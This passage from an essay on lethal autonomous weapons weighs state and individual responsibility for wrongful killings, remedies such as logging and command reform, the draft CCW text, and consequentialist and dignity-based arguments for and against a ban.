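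A state is easier to hold responsible than any individual, because nobody has to find a guilty person first. *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (Zigane, 2026) explains that a state is responsible if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Armed forces are part of the state, so their conduct is attributable to it. The 1977 protocol also protects a person whose surrender the attacker should have recognised, so the army cannot excuse a killing just by saying that nobody recognised the surrender. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) likewise concludes that military AI creates difficulties for individual responsibility but no unique ones for state responsibility.

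Enforcement is much harder. Any state may invoke another state's responsibility for breaching the basic rules of humanitarian law and respond with lawful measures such as suspending arms exports. Zigane finds that states are reluctant to do so because of their alliances and interests in the arms trade. The dead soldier's family usually depends on its own government to press the claim.

### How large the gap is

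Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, thinks that talk of a responsibility gap excuses the people who deploy the weapons too easily. They may be unable to predict which mistakes a weapon will make, but they know it may make some, and they choose to expose others to that risk. If the risk is unreasonable, they are reckless. In the invented case, a commander who never asked whether the drone could recognise surrender is plainly to blame.

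A commander who recklessly uses an autonomous weapon may be morally responsible for a wrongful killing but still lack the intent that a war crime requires. Some deaths will involve no recklessness. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* concludes that nobody is directly liable if nobody intended the violation or acted recklessly. She proposes making states liable for serious violations by these weapons even when no individual has committed a crime.

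Leveringhaus also points to compensation. The United States paid the families of Afghan civilians shot by Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who had left his base without permission and acted entirely outside the chain of command. A state can therefore pay for killings it never ordered. But Bales was also sentenced to life in prison, and compensation alone would not have given the families that punishment.

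Heller objects that human soldiers leave accountability gaps too. In a 2023 article that Bo quotes, he argued that the new gaps matter only if they are "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no war crime, nor does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions.

Bo agrees that prosecutions for unlawful attacks are rare but denies that they have to be. AI adds people and steps to a process in which everyone can already blame someone else. When she wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system, so she and Heller were both making predictions. Heller's comparison does show that an accountability gap cannot by itself disqualify a weapon, or armies would have to give up missiles. But a court can question a soldier about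 what he saw and decide whether his mistake was honest, while in the drone's case it has only the software and people who were not looking.

### Heyns' remedies and the problem of fault

Heyns listed several ways to close the gap in responsibility. States could assign responsibility before using a weapon. They could install recorders and review the footage of every lethal use, whoever the victim was. They could also split responsibility among the candidates, amend the rules on command responsibility, or rely more on state responsibility, except where armed groups use the weapons.

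Recording is the least controversial of these. In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli writes that a tamper-proof log could show when sensor readings conflicted, what probability the system assigned to its conclusion and whether that probability fluctuated. In the invented case, investigators could learn whether the drone's identification of the man as armed was nearly certain or close to a guess. But if an enemy has fed the drone false data, the log may look orderly. A log also can't reveal a human decision that the design never required. Some drone swarms succeed or fail as a group, and no single drone's conduct shows whether the attack was lawful. Oktenli therefore wants lawyers to establish, before a swarm flies, where humans exercise judgement.

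*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, by Champagne and Tonkens, proposes a more ambitious way to assign responsibility in advance, a "blank check" by which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do. An officer who volunteers can hardly complain that she was blamed without warning, which answers part of Sparrow's worry about fairness. But accepting responsibility does not give her a guilty mind, and criminal courts do not let volunteers serve sentences for crimes they did not commit. The scheme works better for penalties that do not imply guilt, such as losing a command.

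The law professor Peter Margulies would hold the commander liable. According to Reason's *Killer Robots*, he also suggests putting autonomous weapons under a separate command, led by officers who understand the weapons' limits, and designing the weapons to refer ambiguous cases for human review. Liability would then match fault more closely, since an officer with that training who sends a drone into the wrong situation has made a bad decision herself.

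Without such changes, a rule for assigning responsibility may pick the wrong person. Bo cites aviation research which found that investigators kept blaming pilots after control had shifted to automated systems. A rule that always named the operator could likewise make the most junior person answer for choices made in a laboratory or a ministry. Splitting responsibility would be fairer, but each share might be too small to deter anyone. State compensation avoids the problem because it does not depend on personal fault, but it would not satisfy Sparrow, who thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

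### Why this objection supports conditions on use

All these remedies are changes to law, equipment or military organisation, so they could weaken the accountability argument but not the dignity argument. If an army recorded every attack, put a trained officer in charge who could refuse to launch, and paid compensation for wrongful deaths, little would remain of the accountability objection. The accountability gap therefore justifies conditions on use and a pause until states meet them, which is close to what Heyns asked for in 2013. It would justify a permanent ban only on weapons for which no arrangement could close the gap.

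Sparrow's version goes further, because he wanted someone to accept responsibility for every enemy death, including lawful ones. That is already close to the dignity argument, and he later based his case on respect rather than responsibility in *Robots and Respect*.

The draft before the CCW takes the conditional approach. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), written by the treaty's group of governmental experts, provides that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". States would have to ensure individual accountability through a human chain of command and investigate incidents that may have broken the law. They would also have to forbid the use of any weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. This ban, which ICRC (2026) singled out in its comments on a later draft, may do more to narrow the gap than the rules on accountability, because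 it would make launching an unpredictable weapon unlawful. The draft does not create a new crime or lower the standard of intent, so the operator and commander in the invented case would be no easier to convict.

Campaigners say these conditions are not enough without control over the weapon itself. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomes the text but insists that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Their argument is fair when applied to the state's responsibility for the killing at the trench, but existing law would probably convict none of the five if they had all acted in good faith.

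## The case against the dignity argument, and the replies

Better records and clearer lines of command would not answer the dignity argument. Some of its critics are consequentialists, who judge a policy by its results, mainly by how many people are wrongly killed under it. Others agree that dignity matters but deny that an autonomous weapon violates it more than a shell or a bomb does.

### The case for weapons that save lives

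The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, began with soldiers' misconduct. In 2006 the US Army's Surgeon General reported on a survey of soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About one in ten admitted to mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat them. The survey did not measure how often troops kill the wrong people, but its results make it hard to assume that a human attacker respects the victim.

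Arkin gave several reasons why a machine might do better. It does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. It can carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that sees through walls, and combine reports from many sources faster than a person. Engineers can build it without fear, anger or "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already expect. Arkin cited the belief that scenario fulfilment contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A machine working alongside soldiers could also report their abuses, and its presence might deter some of them.

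Arkin expected machines to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly, and he listed telling combatants from civilians among the unsolved problems. In a later article he opposed a pre-emptive ban but supported a moratorium, at least until people agree on definitions and find out whether the technology has humanitarian benefits. He was "not averse to a ban" if the technology could not reduce civilian casualties. Heyns also wanted a pause, but evidence of lives saved could not end his objection as it could Arkin's.

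Heyns cited Arkin and the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman for the view that robots might make armed conflict more humane and save lives on all sides. On this view, if a frightened soldier shoots someone whom a machine would have recognised as a civilian, that death is a consequence of banning the machine. Anderson and Waxman also considered the gradual spread of these weapons inevitable and wanted to regulate them through the existing laws of war.

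Heyns accepted much of this. He wrote that autonomous weapons would typically not act out of revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice or fear, that "robots also do not rape", and that the weapons might disarm or immobilise people instead of killing them. He described Arkin's proposal for an "ethical governor", software meant to keep a military robot within the law. He even conceded that there might be an obligation to use autonomous weapons if engineers could make them obey humanitarian law better than the human alternatives. Some human rights groups had made the same argument for "smart" bombs over less accurate ones. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, finds a legal basis for that duty in the 1977 protocol, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians.

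If autonomous weapons proved better at sparing civilians, a state that had joined a ban would have to fight with weapons it knew to be worse for them. Heyns accepted that result on principle. Consequentialists reject it, but they still have to work out how many lives autonomous weapons would save.

### Counting the strikes as well as the deaths

In an invented example, soldiers carry out 100 strikes and wrongly kill 10 people. Machines wrongly kill 4 people in every 100 strikes, but the government uses them more often because they cost less and put no soldiers at risk.

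| Who attacks | Strikes | Wrongful deaths per 100 strikes | Wrongful deaths in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Machines, used equally often | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Machines, at the break-even point | 250 | 4 | 10 |
| Machines, used three times as often | 300 | 4 | 12 |

The break-even point is the original number of strikes multiplied by the soldiers' error rate and divided by the machines' error rate, here 100 × 10 ÷ 4 = 250 strikes. If the machines wrongly killed only 1 person in 100 strikes, the government would have to launch more than 1,000 strikes before wrongful deaths exceeded 10. The table leaves out people the law allows an army to kill, and tripling the strikes might triple their deaths as well. It also leaves out anyone the extra strikes protect.

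Heyns made the same point without numbers. He argued that people hold back from war because they do not want to die, lose loved ones or kill. Autonomous weapons weaken all three restraints for the side that has them, so even if each conflict caused fewer casualties, the total could be higher. He also questioned the usual comparison between sending machines and sending troops. If the public would not support a ground invasion, the alternative to sending machines may be no attack at all.

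The obvious objection is that drones and high-altitude bombing also spare the attacker's soldiers. Heyns replied that reducing a soldier's risk differs in kind from removing it, because a side that risks only money is no longer really taking part in a war. But a pilot flying high over a country without air defences risks very little, and the difference between that and no risk does not affect the calculation.

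Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they would make it easier to go to war, and that critics understate this objection. He cites survey experiments by Robert Johns and Graeme Davies on the public in two Western countries, in which support for military action fell as foreign civilian deaths rose. A weapon that spares civilians would therefore remove a second political restraint. But these experiments measure support for war, not how often governments go to war. A better study would compare how often states used force before and after they acquired armed drones, and separate the effect of the drones from that of the threats the states faced.

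Heller still finds the objection ethically doubtful, because a ban would also expose the soldiers of a country defending itself, such as Ukraine. He quotes Anderson and Waxman's sharper version, which says that withholding protection from soldiers or civilians so that leaders will hesitate means holding those people "as hostages, mere means to pressure political leaders". This is Kant's language, which opponents of autonomous weapons usually use for their own side. The argument counts against using people's danger as a deterrent, but it does not show that the total number of deaths would fall.

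Some consequentialists favour a ban for reasons like these. The philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini distinguishes a narrow consequentialism, concerned with casualties and accuracy, from a wide one that also considers peace and the incentives to start wars. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2019) summarises his argument that swarms of autonomous weapons might destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could strike back, which would weaken deterrence and make striking first more attractive. Saving six lives in every hundred strikes matters little compared with even a small rise in the risk of nuclear war. But nobody can yet measure that rise, and the argument applies much more to long-range swarms than to a gun guarding a base.

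### Is a shell more dignified?

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that dignity singles out autonomous weapons. In a passage quoted by Heller, Birnbacher writes that all the features that make them seem an affront to dignity "might be present in conventional acts of war". Sharkey names Pop and Saxton as further critics of arguments for a ban that rest on dignity. It is hard to say what the concept adds, since the law already condemns weapons that kill indiscriminately or cause needless suffering, and armies have long killed people without considering them as persons.

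Heller gives the example of a B-52 crew bombing from 25,000 feet, who never see the people they kill. Most drone killings, he writes, have been "signature strikes" on groups of men whose behaviour matched a pattern but whose names the attackers did not know. A person under fire also has no way of knowing whether a human or a machine launched the missile. Heller thinks many people would choose an accurate shot from a machine over a bayonet or a flamethrower. He quotes the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who reverses Heyns' argument about hope by suggesting that someone killed by a human may suffer the extra anguish of knowing that the killer could have shown pity and did not.

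These last points are about how it feels to be killed, but Heyns' claim is mainly about how the victim is treated. If the police secretly and unlawfully record a woman's conversations, they wrong her even if she never finds out. A machine could likewise wrong a soldier who dies without learning what killed him. The B-52 example is a more serious difficulty, because the bombing treats its victims in much the way Heyns condemned.

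Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend dignity in several ways, but she concedes that other weapons and technologies do too, and that "dignity" has too many meanings to support a ban on its own. She advises opponents to rely also on the limits of the technology and the danger to peace. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer give nearly the opposite advice in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*. They argue that a campaign about distinguishing combatants from civilians implies that the weapons are acceptable as long as they kill only combatants, so campaigners should put dignity first.

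Rosert and Sauer are right that only an argument from principle protects the combatant, but Sharkey's advice is still safer. A fault still counts against a weapon when many other weapons share it, but a government asked to give up only that weapon will ask why it may keep its artillery, which has the same fault.

### Who has decided to kill

Opponents could answer that a gunner decides to kill, while an autonomous weapon takes that decision away from people. Heller replies that people still make it, because the weapon applies rules they gave it. In a simple example he quotes, the weapon aims and fires if the camera image matches one in the database with a probability above 95%, and otherwise keeps searching. Whoever set the rule and launched the weapon has decided to kill, even without knowing whom. Heller also points to older weapons such as the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early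 1960s, which seeks out any submarine within range, and the CAPTOR mine, which during the Cold War identified Soviet submarines by their sound and fired at them. Soldiers, too, fire into areas where they only suspect an enemy is present.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that critics know a machine has no free will, and object to it taking over a role that used to require human judgement. A torpedo is designed to find a submarine, whereas the systems that worry them identify targets by a much broader set of characteristics. A soldier who fires blindly at a suspected position still understands what it means to kill a person. They also point out that engineers have to train these systems on data as well as program them, so small differences between the data and the battlefield can change what the weapon does. This weakens Heller's example, because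 nobody may have written down the rule by which a trained system recognises an enemy.

Heller has shown that launching the weapon is a decision to kill, but that does not make every such decision good enough. A commander who releases a weapon over one trench for ten minutes has made a judgement about the people in that trench, while one who releases it over a whole province for a month has hardly judged anyone. The dignity argument therefore still supports limits on time, area and type of target, which is close to what Heyns meant by meaningful human control. It does not easily support a ban on every weapon that selects its own target.

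### The soldier who might show mercy

Heller also questions whether soldiers behave as the dignity argument requires. He writes that most people in a firefight want to survive and have no time to reflect on the value of a life. Killing also often troubles people less when they do it remotely, he argues, citing studies that found far lower rates of post-traumatic stress disorder among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat. Compassion cannot prevent mistakes, and by one estimate he cites, misidentification caused 70% of the civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. An estimate for Afghanistan alone is 50%.

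Heller also doubts that mercy towards enemy soldiers is always good. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring weather and had not noticed he was exposed. They scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the German would now tell his friends where their trenches were. Heller adds that the man may later have killed others, and that a country defending itself would lose if enough of its soldiers refused to fire.

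*Programmed to Obey* (2025) replies that the law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to. On this view, the ability to do more than the law requires is central to how law restrains war, so a machine that followed the rules better than any soldier would still lack something important. That seems right about the Anzio soldiers, who broke no rule of humanitarian law by sparing the German. It is less clear how often such restraint occurs. Arkin cites S.L.A. Marshall's finding that only 15% of the American soldiers he interviewed in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions, a figure that historians have since disputed. Heller cites 90% for Vietnam. Neither figure measures mercy, because a soldier may also hold fire from fear, confusion or lack of a clear shot.

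Schwarz and Renic deny that the case against autonomous weapons depends on soldiers behaving well. They argue that lawmakers designed the law of war for flawed human beings, and that it does not fit a machine outside human relations, however well the machine performs. In their earlier *Crimes of Dispassion*, they compared autonomous weapons with historical episodes of systematic killing. They claimed that turning killing into a technical process encourages people to devalue the targets and weakens the moral agency of everyone involved, from the commander to the operator.

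But people carried out those historical killings, so having a human at each step does not prevent the harm that Renic and Schwarz fear. This is supported by one of their own examples, the American targeting system Project Maven, in which a person approves as many as 80 suggested targets an hour. A journalist described the process as a staccato of "Accept, Accept, Accept". As Asaro had warned, people who choose targets show the respect claimed for human targeting only when they have the time and information to exercise judgement, and armies often give them neither.

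### What evidence could settle

No experiment can show whether the wrong lies in a person's death or in how it was decided. But many people who oppose these weapons on principle accept that the number of lives saved matters at some point. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, whom Heller quotes, object that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, yet they think that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 "might very well override" the objection. Sparrow thinks the case against the weapons has weaker theoretical foundations than critics have sometimes claimed, though strong enough to support a prohibition. Daniele Amoroso and colleagues, by contrast, hold that no foreseeable technical improvement could override respect for dignity. The main disagreement is therefore about whether saving enough lives could ever justify the weapons, and how many would be enough.

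Whether machines make fewer mistakes than people is an empirical question. Heyns reported the view that machines should be judged against the conduct of the people who would otherwise decide. One way to do this would be a Turing test for targeting. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. Here, examiners would put the same situations to machines and trained soldiers, and judges would assess the decisions without knowing who had made them. The judges should ask whether the machine's decisions were at least as lawful as the soldiers', rather than whether they could tell them apart, because a machine indistinguishable from soldiers would have to copy their mistakes. Passing the test would not show whether armies should use the machine.

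The evidence in the 2025 debate falls well short of such a test. Bo pointed out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and that an accuracy rate from one sample of data may not hold in new circumstances. Heller had cited a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy. He had also cited a weapons detector, which Schwarz and Renic traced to a promotional video about shopping malls and hotels. In reply, Heller relied on laboratory studies of human judgement and records of how accurately soldiers shoot. Neither he nor Schwarz and Renic offered figures for autonomous weapons and soldiers on the same kind of mission.

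Each side accused the other of relying on faith. Heller's position could at least be proved wrong, because he promises to join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if the machines cannot do better than people. He expects them to do so first in the air and at sea, and perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He also puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, as Heyns did in 2013.

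Some claims from 2012 and 2013 about what computers cannot do are already out of date. Heyns wrote of a robot's "inability to understand context", and the roboticist Noel Sharkey argued that a robot, unlike a person, could not recognise insurgents burying their dead. General-purpose AI models can now describe such a scene, infer what the people in it are probably doing and discuss how a legal rule applies to them. Engineers also do not need the programmable definition of a civilian that Noel Sharkey said did not exist, because these systems learn from examples. Heller also underestimated the pace of progress when he thought in 2023 that common sense would probably require artificial general intelligence, which he placed decades away.

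Doubts about reliability remain reasonable, because recognising surrender through smoke when the enemy is trying to deceive the sensors is harder than understanding a clear photograph. Heyns' statement that robots lack compassion is a different kind of claim, which better performance does not refute. The argument from principle does not depend on any of these limits, because Heyns and Asaro both assumed, for the sake of argument, that the machines could obey the law. But as the machines improve, acting on that argument may lead to more deaths.
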